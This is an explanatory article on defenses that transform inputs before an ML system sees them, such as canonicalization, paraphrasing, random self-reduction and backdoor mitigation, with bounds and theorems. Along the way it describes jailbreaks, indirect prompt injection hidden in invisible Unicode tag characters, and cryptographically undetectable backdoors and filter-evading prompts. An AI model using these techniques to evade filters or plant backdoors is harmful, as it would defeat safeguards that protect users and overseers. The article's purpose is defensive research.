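# Reducing unknown threats to known ones: defenses that map inputs into a distribution a system can handle

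## What it means to reduce an unknown threat to a known one

Attackers can design inputs that make machine-learning systems fail, and nobody can list all such inputs in advance. One family of defenses transforms every input, hostile or harmless, before the system processes it. The designers choose the transformation so that any input becomes a kind the system already handles well. They then need to know how the system behaves on the transformed inputs, which is a smaller problem than foreseeing every attack. The idea is older than modern machine learning, and ordinary file servers rely on it.

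Suppose a server lets visitors open only the files in one folder. Many different paths can lead to the same file. A path may start from the top of the disk or from the current folder, and it may also pass through a link that points somewhere else or include the special name that means "go up one folder". So a path can begin with the name of the permitted folder and still lead out of it. The Java coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University recommend converting every path to its canonical form, the single representative of all its equivalent versions, before comparing it with the list of permitted files. This is simpler than trying to list every way a path could leave the folder. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check first and convert afterwards, so that a harmless-looking path passes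 the check and then turns into a forbidden one.

If the server converts each path to its standard form before checking it against the list of forbidden files, a new way of disguising a path doesn't help an attacker, provided the conversion undoes it. The disguised request becomes an ordinary request for a forbidden file by its proper name, which the list already blocks.

### The map and the protected system

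The defense applies a map T to every input x before passing it to the protected system f, so the user receives f(T(x)) instead of f(x). On the server, T resolves the path, and f checks the list and opens the file. The hardened distribution consists of the kind of inputs on which f was trained, tested or proved to behave well. The reduction works to the extent that T(x) falls in this distribution whatever x is.

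Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) write the goal as an equation in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. If x₀ is an original input and x* is the attacker's altered copy, then f(T(x*)) should equal f(x₀), where T is the defense's transformation and f is the model. This fits a photograph with a few changed pixels, but it fits less well when the attacker has written the whole input, as people who attack chatbots usually do, because there is no original to recover. In that case, the sensible goal is for f to handle T(x) as safely as it handles anything else in the hardened distribution.

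The system f will sometimes fail even on inputs from the hardened distribution, and the rate at which it does is the known-threat failure rate. The residual gap is the failure rate on mapped attacks minus that rate. If f fails on 2% of inputs from the hardened distribution and on 9% of attacks after the map, the gap is seven percentage points, which a better map could in principle remove. Removing the other two points would require improving f itself.

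Neither resolving paths nor checking them gives much protection alone. A server that resolves each path and then opens it without checking exposes every file it can read. If a server has a perfect list of permitted files but compares paths with it before resolving them, it still has the weakness in MITRE's catalogue.

A cleaner example comes from computer science of the 1980s. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a program that adds and subtracts modulo n (as on a clock face with n hours) and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. An attacker who knows a bad sum can submit it every time. The remedy is never to run the program on the sum as submitted:

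- To add x and y, pick a random number u.
- Run the program on x + u and on y − u, then use it to add the two results. The u cancels, leaving x + y.
- Repeat with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer.

If each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, all three succeed at least 55% of the time, so the majority answer over enough repetitions is very likely to be correct. The map is the random split, and it works without anyone identifying which sums the program gets wrong. The hardened distribution is random sums, on which the program is right 85% of the time.

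### The attacks, and how researchers score them

Four kinds of attack recur in this subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines all four in slightly different words.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard example is an image that looks unchanged to a person but that a classifier mislabels. Researchers have also altered physical objects this way, for instance by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

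A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. One that Vassilev and colleagues discuss replaces a forbidden word with a picture of the word made from typed characters. A chatbot may refuse a request containing the plain word but answer the same request with the drawn one, because its refusal training didn't cover that form. A map could close this gap by turning both forms into the same plain text.

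*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override the instructions of its user, who is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this version "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. It is possible because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel.

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that a secret trigger sets off. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The model is 90% accurate, but it passes a fraudulent return if the filer makes a small change to how the address is written, and the company sells that knowledge. If the authority rewrote every address in one standard format, it would destroy this trigger without having to find it, though the company could have hidden the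 trigger in another field.

For image classifiers, the usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. For language models, it is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a jailbreak in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The jailbreak appends a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), found by an automatic search with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations. With no defense, it succeeded in 79% of attempts on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B, the two models the search had used, but in 4% on ChatGLM-6B, which the search had not used.

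### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, while a *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Most real cases lie between the two, and researchers call them *gray-box*.

In ordinary security, Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the enemy knows the method and to keep only a key secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applied this principle to classifiers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise advises practitioners to plan for adversaries who know the defenses and adapt. An *adaptive attacker* designs the attack to defeat the defense. The natural attack on a map is an *end-to-end attack*, which treats f(T(x)) as one function and optimises against the map and the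 protected system together. If the map is random, the random draw is the closest thing to a key, because the attacker may know what kind of noise the defender adds but not the noise a particular input will get.

Defenses that ignore the rule tend to get broken. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr and others, who broke 13 published defenses with attacks tailored to them. How strictly to apply the rule is open to dispute, though. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as only an aspiration for language models, partly because companies keep their models' parameters secret. They add that anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to remove its refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak.

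### Why not detect the attack?

The obvious alternative is to detect hostile inputs and reject them. Researchers tried this early, using a detector, which is a second predictor that labels each input as tampered with or clean. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) showed that the adversarial examples of the time followed a different statistical distribution from ordinary data. A statistical test needed as few as 10 to 100 inputs to flag a batch containing them. A classifier with an extra "adversarial" output either caught more than 80% of them or forced the attacker to make alterations more than 150% larger.

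Vassilev and colleagues recount that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and that Tramèr proved detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is the original problem. They also cite a theorem showing that unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected reliably when those inputs overlap with ordinary ones.

Detection has worked better on text, at least against some attacks. Jain and colleagues filtered prompts by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The strings from the automatic search are gibberish, so the filter caught practically all of them. The plain filter mostly failed when the attacker also optimised for low perplexity. A version that scored the text in short windows still stopped about 80% of attacks at the highest low-perplexity setting at which the jailbreak worked. Jain and colleagues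 attributed this to the weakness of the text optimisers available in 2023. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts, too many for a product that rejects whatever it flags.

A previously unseen attack can use fluent, ordinary text. Vassilev and colleagues describe Crescendo, a jailbreak that uses seemingly benign prompts over several turns, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to catch. A detector relies on some trait that separates hostile inputs from the rest, so attackers will look for new attacks that lack it. With backdoors, such a trait may be impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

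Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) formally define "defense by detection" and "defense by mitigation" in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. Mapping inputs is mitigation, which Goldwasser and colleagues compare to hand washing because it removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The comparison is a little generous to maps, since most of them do some harm. A detector's mistakes affect the few users it flags, while a map alters everyone's input. Tramèr's result also applies to maps, because a classifier with a good map in front of it is itself a robust classifier, so building the pair is as hard as the original problem. A map does change the defender's task, though. It has to remove whatever the attack depends on, but it doesn't have to tell attacks apart from ordinary inputs. The two approaches can also be combined. Jain and colleagues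 think the most realistic use of a map like paraphrasing is on prompts a detector has flagged, so that a user flagged by mistake gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

### Why not just train on attacks?

*Adversarial training* generates attacks while the model is learning and trains it to answer them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defenses for classifiers that have proved resilient. It takes a lot of compute, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

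Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, observe that most adversarial training methods protect only against the specific attack used in training, and that attempts to extend protection to unseen attacks have considerably reduced performance. For language models, even known attacks are hard to train on. According to Jain and colleagues, an image attack strong enough for training takes one to five gradient computations, while the text attack they studied takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Backdoors are harder still to train against. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, point out that adversarial training against a backdoor requires knowing the trigger, which the defender does not know.

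Adversarial training makes the model f more robust but does not change the input x, so an attack unlike the training examples reaches the model unaltered. If a map processes the input first, adversarial training only has to prepare the model for what the map can produce. Some theory also supports doing work after the input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), an October 2026 revision of the paper on mitigation and detection, proves that a defense that spends extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defense that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and does not favor any particular map used in practice.

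### The maps

Every map has to destroy what the attack depends on and keep what the user meant, and these goals conflict. Nie and colleagues, who add noise to an image and then rebuild it with a generative model, need enough noise to remove the attacker's changes but not so much that the subject of the picture is lost. Jain and colleagues, who paraphrase the input, hope that the paraphrasing model will preserve a natural instruction but fail to reproduce an attack string exactly enough for it to work.

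A map can also fail by leaving the input too close to the attacker's original. Adding noise to an input and averaging the model's answers works against small alterations, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that it does not protect against a malicious developer, who can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. Their own method, like the addition example, runs the model on random points drawn from the whole population.

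The last row of the table stretches the definition because Lin and colleagues transform the model rather than its inputs. They plant backdoors in a suspect model, find that the unknown backdoors come to behave like the planted ones, and then train the shared behavior away.

| Map | What it changes | What it should preserve | Known threat that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonicalization | The spelling or encoding of the input | What the input refers to | A forbidden request in standard form |
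| Retokenization | How the text splits into tokens | The text itself | A harmful request that works under any split |
| Added noise | Pixels or characters, at random | The overall content | Ordinary mistakes on noisy inputs |
| Generative purification | Fine detail, which a generative model rebuilds | What the image shows | Ordinary mistakes on rebuilt images |
| Paraphrasing | The wording | The meaning of the request | A harmful request in plain prose |
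| Planting known backdoors | The model's parameters | Behavior on clean inputs | Backdoors whose triggers the defender chose |

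## The conditions under which the reduction holds

A system protected by a map can fail in three ways. It can make the kind of mistake it already makes on inputs from the hardened distribution. The map can produce an input unlike those in the hardened distribution. The map can also change the input so that a right answer to the mapped version is wrong for the original. Adding the probabilities of these three failures gives an upper limit on how often the whole system fails.

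### The bound

Take one input x that an attacker has chosen, and suppose the map T is random, so that T(x) has a probability distribution of its own. Three quantities matter:

- p is the known-threat failure rate.
- d is the total variation distance between T(x) and the hardened distribution, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event.
- m is the probability that the map changes the right answer, so that T(x) calls for a different response from x.

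Let A be the set of all inputs that f gets wrong. An input from the hardened distribution lands in A with probability p. The probability of any event differs by at most d between that distribution and the distribution of T(x), so T(x) lands in A with probability at most p + d. If T(x) is not in A, f answers it correctly, and that answer is also correct for x unless the map changed the right answer, which happens with probability m. The total failure rate is therefore at most p + d + m.

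With p = 1%, d = 3% and m = 2%, the system fails on at most 6% of attempts. The residual gap is at most d + m, or five percentage points.

The real failure rate may be well below the bound, but a defender shouldn't rely on that, because an attacker who knows f will look for an x whose extra 3% of probability falls inside A. If such an x exists, the p + d part of the bound is exact.

The values of d and m must hold for the worst input an attacker could send. Suppose a defender maps 100 old attacks and finds a distance of 3% for 99 of them and 60% for the last. The average is under 4%, but an attacker who finds out will send only the last kind, for which the bound is 63%. If the collection had not included that kind, the defender would have measured 3% throughout. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks on ten detectors, and each attack used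 an objective written for the particular defense. A distance measured on old attacks gives no assurance against an attack designed that way.

The bound also covers only one attempt. If each attempt succeeded 6% of the time independently, an attacker with 20 attempts would get through at least once about 71% of the time. The defender can also use repetition, by mapping the same input three times with fresh randomness and taking the majority answer. An attack would then succeed only if at least two of the three runs failed, which happens about 1% of the time. Majority voting works for labels such as "fraud" and "not fraud", but it is harder to apply to essays.

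The bound is nearly useless for a map with no randomness, because such a map sends x to a single point, and the total variation distance between a single point and any widely spread distribution is close to 100%. The defender then needs f to be right on *every* output of the map. A file server can meet this requirement because its check is a simple comparison that works on any path in standard form. A neural network that is right on 99% of standardized inputs does not meet it, since the attacker can look for the other 1%.

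### When the distance is zero

For functions that computer scientists call *randomly self-reducible*, d is exactly zero for every input. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) define this property in *Learning Randomized Reductions* using query functions and a recovery function. The *query functions* turn the input x and some random bits into k new inputs, each uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, whatever x is. The *recovery function* then computes the answer for x from the answers to the k queries. The queries may depend on each other, as long as each is uniform on its own.

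Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction p of all inputs. Each of the k queries then gets a wrong answer with probability p, so the recovered answer is wrong with probability at most k × p. Here d and m are zero because the queries are perfectly uniform and the recovery is exact.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a case with k = 1, in a proof about transformers that answer without writing out their reasoning. The task is to multiply a long sequence of group elements, for example to find the combined effect of n shuffles of a deck of cards, g₁ to gₙ. The reduction draws n + 1 random shuffles, h₀ to hₙ, and replaces each gᵢ with "undo hᵢ₋₁, then do gᵢ, then do hᵢ". When the new sequence is multiplied, every random shuffle except h₀ and hₙ cancels against its own reversal, and those two are easy to undo at the end. The new sequence is uniformly random even if the original was the worst one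 possible. So with this reduction, a program that fails on 1% of random sequences will fail on any given sequence exactly 1% of the time.

Polynomials need more queries. Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that a polynomial of degree k over a finite field (arithmetic modulo a prime, for example) is randomly self-reducible with k + 1 queries, provided the field is large enough. To find the polynomial's value at x, the reduction picks a random direction and queries k + 1 other points on the line through x in that direction. Those values determine the polynomial on the whole line, including at x. For degree 4, if a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the reduction gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs can make the error rate as small as needed.

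For four decades, experts had to find such reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues automated the search by sampling a program at related random points and fitting equations to the results. The basic version of their method found reductions for 43 of 80 test functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. A version in which a language model proposes new query functions found reductions for 64. All 80 are mathematical functions with known formulas, such as logarithms and hyperbolic sines. There is no such formula for deciding whether a request is harmful, and it is unclear what a uniformly random request would be.

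### Checking the faulty adder

To repair the faulty adder, Goldwasser and colleagues make three calls to it for each sum. On a clock with 12 hours, let x = 7, y = 8 and the random number u = 9:

1. The first call should return 7 + 9 = 16, which is 4 on the clock.
2. The second should return 8 − 9 = −1, which is 11.
3. The third should return 4 + 11 = 15, which is 3, the same as 7 + 8.

When each call fails 15% of the time, one pass through the three steps is right at least 55% of the time, or about 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) if the errors are independent. Both rates are lower than the original program's 85% on random sums, but they apply to every sum, including one the attacker picked because the program always gets it wrong. At 61%, a majority vote over about 100 passes (300 calls) reduces the error to 1%. At 55%, it would take about 540 passes.

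This argument relies on the errors in the example falling on sums chosen independently at random, because none of the three calls is itself a uniformly random sum. The first call always has x as its first term, and only n of the n² possible additions begin with x. Someone placing errors deliberately could spoil all n of these, which make up only 1/n of the whole table, and the first call would then fail every time. When the errors are random and n is large, they are extremely unlikely to concentrate in this way.

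If the errors are placed on purpose, every call has to be uniformly random over all n² sums. One way to do this is to pick random u and v, have the program compute u + v and (x − u) + (y − v), and add the two answers. Each call is then a uniformly random sum, so both answers are right at least 70% of the time, wherever the errors are. The defender must do the last addition without the program. This is pointless for addition, because a defender who can add doesn't need the program, but it makes sense for functions that are much harder to compute than a sum.

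### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a set of errors planted in a model on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can hide one from every feasible test. Checking the model's accuracy on held-out data won't reveal the backdoor, because such data rarely contains inputs that trigger it.

The paper gives two kinds of construction. The first can add a backdoor to any model using a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the clean version, and further training may not remove the backdoor. The second construction stays hidden even from a defender who can read all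 the model's parameters and its training data. The supplier trains the model honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proofs for the second construction cover two simple kinds of model, not the deep networks now in use.

A defender therefore can't rely on finding the backdoor, so the paper calls for ways to neutralize backdoors without detecting them. The method it analyzes adds random noise to each input. For this to work, the defender has to know how much the attacker can change an input, and a developer who knows the noise in advance can prepare a backdoor that still works despite it.

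### Security as canonicalization

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* tries to use random self-reducibility to remove undetectable backdoors from a model bought from an untrusted supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues first had to define what removing such a backdoor means. Many different models have, say, 99% accuracy on the same task. They define an attack as the deliberate choice of one of these models, so the defense should undo the effect of that choice.

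In this definition, the defender picks a distribution of clean models, such as the one honest training would have produced, without looking at the suspect model. A *mitigator* is a procedure that can query the suspect model and, if needed, draw fresh labeled examples. It is secure if, whenever the suspect model is accurate enough, it outputs an accurate model whose distribution is almost exactly the clean one. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be too small to matter in practice. A mitigator therefore canonicalizes models, converting every sufficiently accurate one to the same standard distribution.

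The definition allows the mitigated model to be wrong on any particular input, since a clean model makes the same kind of mistakes. But the attacker can no longer control which inputs the model gets wrong. A tax evader could still escape detection by luck, but the model's supplier could not sell them a way to do it.

Training a new model from scratch would trivially satisfy this definition, so a mitigator is useful only if it needs fewer resources than retraining. A *global* mitigator outputs a complete clean model. A *local* mitigator takes a single input and outputs only the clean model's answer to it, which can require far fewer resources.

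### Fourier-heavy functions

The global result concerns functions of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, where a parity is the product of some subset of the bits. A function is *Fourier-heavy* with threshold τ if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

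Suppose the true labels follow a heavy function with τ = 0.3. Goldwasser and colleagues require the suspect model's average squared error to be at most (τ/6)², which is 0.0025 here. Each of the model's weights is then within 0.1 of the true weight, wherever the attacker put the errors. So every parity in the function has a weight of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight of at most 0.1. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. It returns the same list for every suspect model that meets the accuracy requirement.

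The mitigator keeps only the list, discards the suspect model's weights, and estimates new ones from fresh labeled examples. The attacker could have influenced the result only through the list, which does not depend on what the attacker did.

Mitigation can be much faster than learning from scratch. If each parity involves at most log n bits, mitigation takes polynomial time, while the standard learning method takes time that grows like n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learner exists.

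However, the suspect model must be very accurate. For yes/no labels, it may be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. No weight in such a function can exceed 1, so even in the best case the model must be right more than 99.3% of the time. The tax authority's fraud model is right only 90% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover it, whatever the true labels are. In the log n case, τ is 2/n, so with 100 bits the model could be wrong on only about three inputs in a million.

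### Linear and polynomial functions

Goldwasser and colleagues built local mitigators for models that predict numbers, starting with the case where the true labels are close to a linear function of n real variables. The adder's method, which would pick a random point u and query the suspect model at u and x − u, can fail here because the inputs lie in a bounded region. The point x − u may fall outside that region, where the model's accuracy on ordinary data doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

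Their solution picks a uniformly random point in the region and then a second point on the line from x through the first. The method chooses the second point so that it is also uniformly distributed over the region. Picking it evenly along the line would not achieve this, because in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge, and the point would land near x far too often. The mitigator then reads the suspect model's values at the two points, draws a straight line through those values and extends it back to x. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

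The median works because the bad pairs are a minority. The mitigator discards pairs whose points are too close together to give a stable line, and keeps at least one pair in eight on average. If the suspect model is inaccurate on at most 1% of inputs, the proof shows that at most 32% of the remaining pairs are bad. However wrong the attacker makes the bad pairs, the median stays within the range of the good ones.

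The mitigator needs no fresh labeled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch takes a number that grows with the number of variables, n. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. But extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n. With 100 variables, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a suspect model accurate to within 1/2,000 on 99% of inputs. The attacker can also still choose where the answer falls within the margin of error. An improved version removes this systematic bias and magnifies errors less, but it needs some fresh examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

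For polynomials of degree k, the mitigator uses k + 1 points on the line, as in Lipton's reduction. Learning from scratch would take a number of examples that grows like n to a power proportional to k, while the mitigator again needs none. However, it magnifies the model's error by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 730 million for 100 variables and degree 3, leaving out constant factors. The model would therefore have to be accurate to about nine decimal places, and few trained models are. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a large magnification is unavoidable in a closely related problem, so a better algorithm may not help much.

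### Why the assumptions concern the true labels

These theorems require the suspect model to be accurate on average and the true labels to have the right structure (linear, for example) on uniformly distributed inputs. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of fresh labeled examples, about 10,000 for a threshold of 1%, so only the second condition is a real security assumption.

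A defense can reasonably make assumptions about the true labels, because a malicious developer who builds the model does not control them. For example, the developer does not decide which tax returns are fraudulent. But the developer can violate an assumption about how the model behaves near a given input, such as the one randomized smoothing relies on.

Real tasks rarely satisfy the second condition. For example, tax returns are not uniformly distributed over a convex region, and fraud is not a linear function of the entries. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

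### Where mitigation cannot help

Two negative results in the same paper show that some structure is necessary. The first concerns a mitigator that has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Suppose the suspect model is correct on every input. Mitigation is then the problem of learning a function while being able to query its value anywhere, and Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries barely help a learner that must handle every distribution. A learner without them can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and look up the answer to each query. So no mitigator can use substantially fewer resources than training afresh for all distributions at once. The positive results depend on an exception to Feldman's argument, which fails when the inputs are known to be uniform because the sample is too small to resemble a uniform distribution over all inputs.

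The other result keeps the inputs uniform but gives the labels no structure, as if a coin toss had decided each one. The labels of some inputs then give no information about the rest, so the best a mitigator can do is store the labels it has seen and guess the others. A learner with about twice as many random examples as the mitigator's examples and queries combined does just as well, so querying the suspect model gives the mitigator very little advantage.

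Both results assume that the defender can only query the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the defender the model's full description and treats defense as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and must change the model's answer on it while changing at most a fraction ε of all answers. The defender then sees either the clean model with an ordinary input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which. Since the model's answers are yes or no, telling the two cases apart is equivalent to recovering the clean model's answer.

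With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class that is efficiently learnable. For decision trees of moderate size with uniform inputs, defense takes only as long as running one tree, which is faster than learning. But for general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defense exists under standard assumptions about how well programs can be obfuscated. A large neural network is arguably much closer to a general circuit than to a decision tree, so the negative result seems more relevant. The defender's job is also easier here than in the tax example, because the trigger is random instead of designed by the supplier.

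Whether the reduction holds also depends on the relative computing power of the attacker and the defender. Gluch and colleagues prove that when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, at least one of two cases applies to every learnable classification task. In the first, a stronger attacker has a single attack that fools every weaker defender and looks to them like ordinary data. In the second, a stronger defender can withstand every weaker attacker. Defenders may process the input in any way before answering, so in the first case no map they could compute with their resources would help. The theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a practical task such as recognizing road signs. It also covers only classification. Tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, may have neither a universal attack nor a fixed defense when the gap in resources is slightly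 smaller.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of producing hostile prompts for it that are indistinguishable from the innocent ones to any filter much faster than the model. Each hostile prompt hides its instruction in a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The model can do enough computation to recover the instruction, but the filter can't. The proof assumes that such puzzles are secure.

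This theorem covers only filters that accept or reject a prompt, so it does not imply that maps fail. A map rewrites the prompt, and a paraphrase could well destroy the puzzle, because the model in this construction recovers it from the exact sequence of tokens. The theorem also doesn't cover a map that does as much computation as the model, as may happen when one large language model paraphrases for another. It shows that a model with this weakness exists, but doesn't show that any model in use has it.

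A separate theorem by Ball and colleagues, about filters that rewrite prompts, does apply to maps. It relies on a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in a text that only someone with a secret key can recognize. If a watermark survives every edit the map is allowed to make, then there is a model that shares the key with the attacker, behaves normally on innocent prompts, and produces harmful output whenever it detects the watermark. An efficient map limited to those edits can't tell the hostile prompts from some innocent ones, so it must either reject both or let the attack through. The theorem doesn't cover a map whose edits destroy the watermark, or a model that shares no key with the attacker.

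The watermark example also shows why statistical tests can't establish d. After the map, d is close to 100% for hostile and innocent prompts, because the event "this text carries the watermark" is almost certain for one group and almost impossible for the other. But no efficient test can tell the two groups apart, so a defender who compared them would conclude that d is close to zero. The bound p + d + m still holds, but with d this large it doesn't limit anything.

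## Giving equivalent inputs one form: canonicalization and retokenization

Canonicalization uses no randomness, so the bound p + d + m is of little use here. Canonicalization can instead provide an exact guarantee, but only against the ways of disguising an input that its designers anticipated.

The designers first choose an *equivalence relation*, a rule for deciding which inputs count as the same. Every input must be equivalent to itself, equivalence must work in both directions, and if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x must be equivalent to z. This rule sorts the inputs into separate groups. The designers then choose one member of each group as its canonical form, and the canonicalizer c maps every member of the group to that form, so c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent. Since c(x) is in the same group as x, its canonical form is also c(x). This makes c *idempotent*,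 meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

A canonicalization map c gives equivalent inputs the same form, so if x and y are equivalent, f(c(x)) = f(c(y)) for any protected system f, however badly built. An attacker with a million equivalent versions of a request effectively has one. If x and y are not equivalent, f receives two different inputs, and c does not make f treat them alike. For example, suppose a filter blocks messages containing the word "casino", and c converts each message to lowercase first. The filter now catches all 64 ways of capitalizing the word, but replacing the "o" with a zero still gets past it.

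The designers could widen the relation to cover zeros, but a wider relation can merge inputs that someone needs to keep apart. A map that ignores capitals gives "Polish" and "polish" the same form. On a server with case-sensitive file names, it can also give two different files the same name.

### Decoding before checking

File paths on the web can also arrive encoded. A browser may write any character as a percent sign followed by a numeric code, so A can appear as %41. Microsoft's web server, IIS, twice made the mistake of checking paths before fully decoding them. In one case, which Microsoft fixed in 2000, the server looked for attempts to leave the permitted folder before it had decoded some unusual encodings of the slash.

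In 2001, Microsoft fixed a second flaw, in which the server decoded a request, checked the result and then decoded it again. The percent sign has its own code, %25, so an attacker could encode a path twice. For example, %2541 becomes %41 after one decoding and A after two. A forbidden path encoded twice passed the server's check, and the second decoding turned it back into the forbidden path. The Nimda worm used both flaws to spread in September 2001.

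Percent-decoding is not idempotent, so decoding before checking is safe only if no later component decodes again. Decoding until the text stops changing would remove this risk, but it would corrupt any file name that literally contains the characters %41. It is safer to pass on the decoded path in a form that later components use without decoding it again.

### Look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. Each of its *normalization forms* converts both to the same sequence. Compatibility normalization, a broader version, also converts full-width, raised and joined letters to ordinary ones. The standard guarantees that these conversions are idempotent, meaning that applying the same one again changes nothing.

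Neither version merges letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", and neither removes the invisible zero-width space. Unicode publishes a separate table of confusable characters, but it is meant only for checking whether two names look alike, because replacing the letters themselves would ruin ordinary Russian text.

In 2013, Spotify found that attackers could hijack accounts because its username canonicalizer wasn't idempotent, meaning that a second pass could change the result of the first. As the company explained in a blog post, *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, the canonicalizer was meant to convert every username to lowercase, but it turned superscript capitals into ordinary capitals on the first pass and into lowercase only on the second. An attacker could register "bigbird" in superscript capitals, because nobody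 owned "BIGBIRD", and then request a password reset. The reset page ran the conversion again and changed the password of the real "bigbird". Spotify fixed this by rejecting names that changed on a second pass.

### When two programs read the same input differently

Even a well-designed canonical form fails if the program that checks the input and the program that acts on it interpret it differently. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) studied this problem for network monitors in *Network Intrusion Detection*. A monitor inspects the packets entering a site to infer what data the receiving computer will get. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. An attacker can therefore send two versions of the same piece of data, one with a counter too low to reach its destination. The monitor picks up both and can't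 determine which one the computer received.

Their solution was a *traffic normalizer*, a device that all incoming traffic passes through. It rewrites packets so that they can be interpreted in only one way, for instance by reassembling fragments and raising counters that are too low. Because it removes ambiguities before the packets reach the computers behind it, it works without information about how each computer would resolve them. Their program could process 100,000 packets per second in tests that copied traffic from memory to memory.

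Normalizing also has drawbacks. Raising the counters breaks a common diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. When the normalizer restarts, it has no record of the connections already in progress, so it may handle them incorrectly.

Websites that accept formatted text from users have a similar problem. A *sanitizer* parses the submitted HTML, removes anything that could run as code, and writes the rest out as text, which the visitor's browser then parses again. Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues showed in *mXSS Attacks* (2013) that browsers sometimes rewrote harmless-looking HTML when a page inserted it, and that the rewritten version could run an attacker's code. The sanitizer's check was correct, but it applied to a different document from the one the browser displayed. According to the HTML standard, writing out a parsed page and parsing it again may produce a different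 structure. A newer browser function, setHTML, avoids the mismatch by parsing, cleaning and inserting the text in one operation.

### Text that only the model can see

A person and a language model may read the same text differently. Unicode includes a block of 128 "tag" characters, most of them invisible copies of the basic Latin letters and symbols. An attacker can use these characters to hide a prompt injection in an email, where the recipient can't see it but some models can read it.

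Developers' documentation from 2025 recommends or describes removing such characters before the model reads the text. One example is Amazon Web Services' *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* (2025), which also explains that the removal is not always idempotent in Java. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and deleting one character can bring together two stray halves that form another. Amazon therefore advises repeating the deletion until nothing changes.

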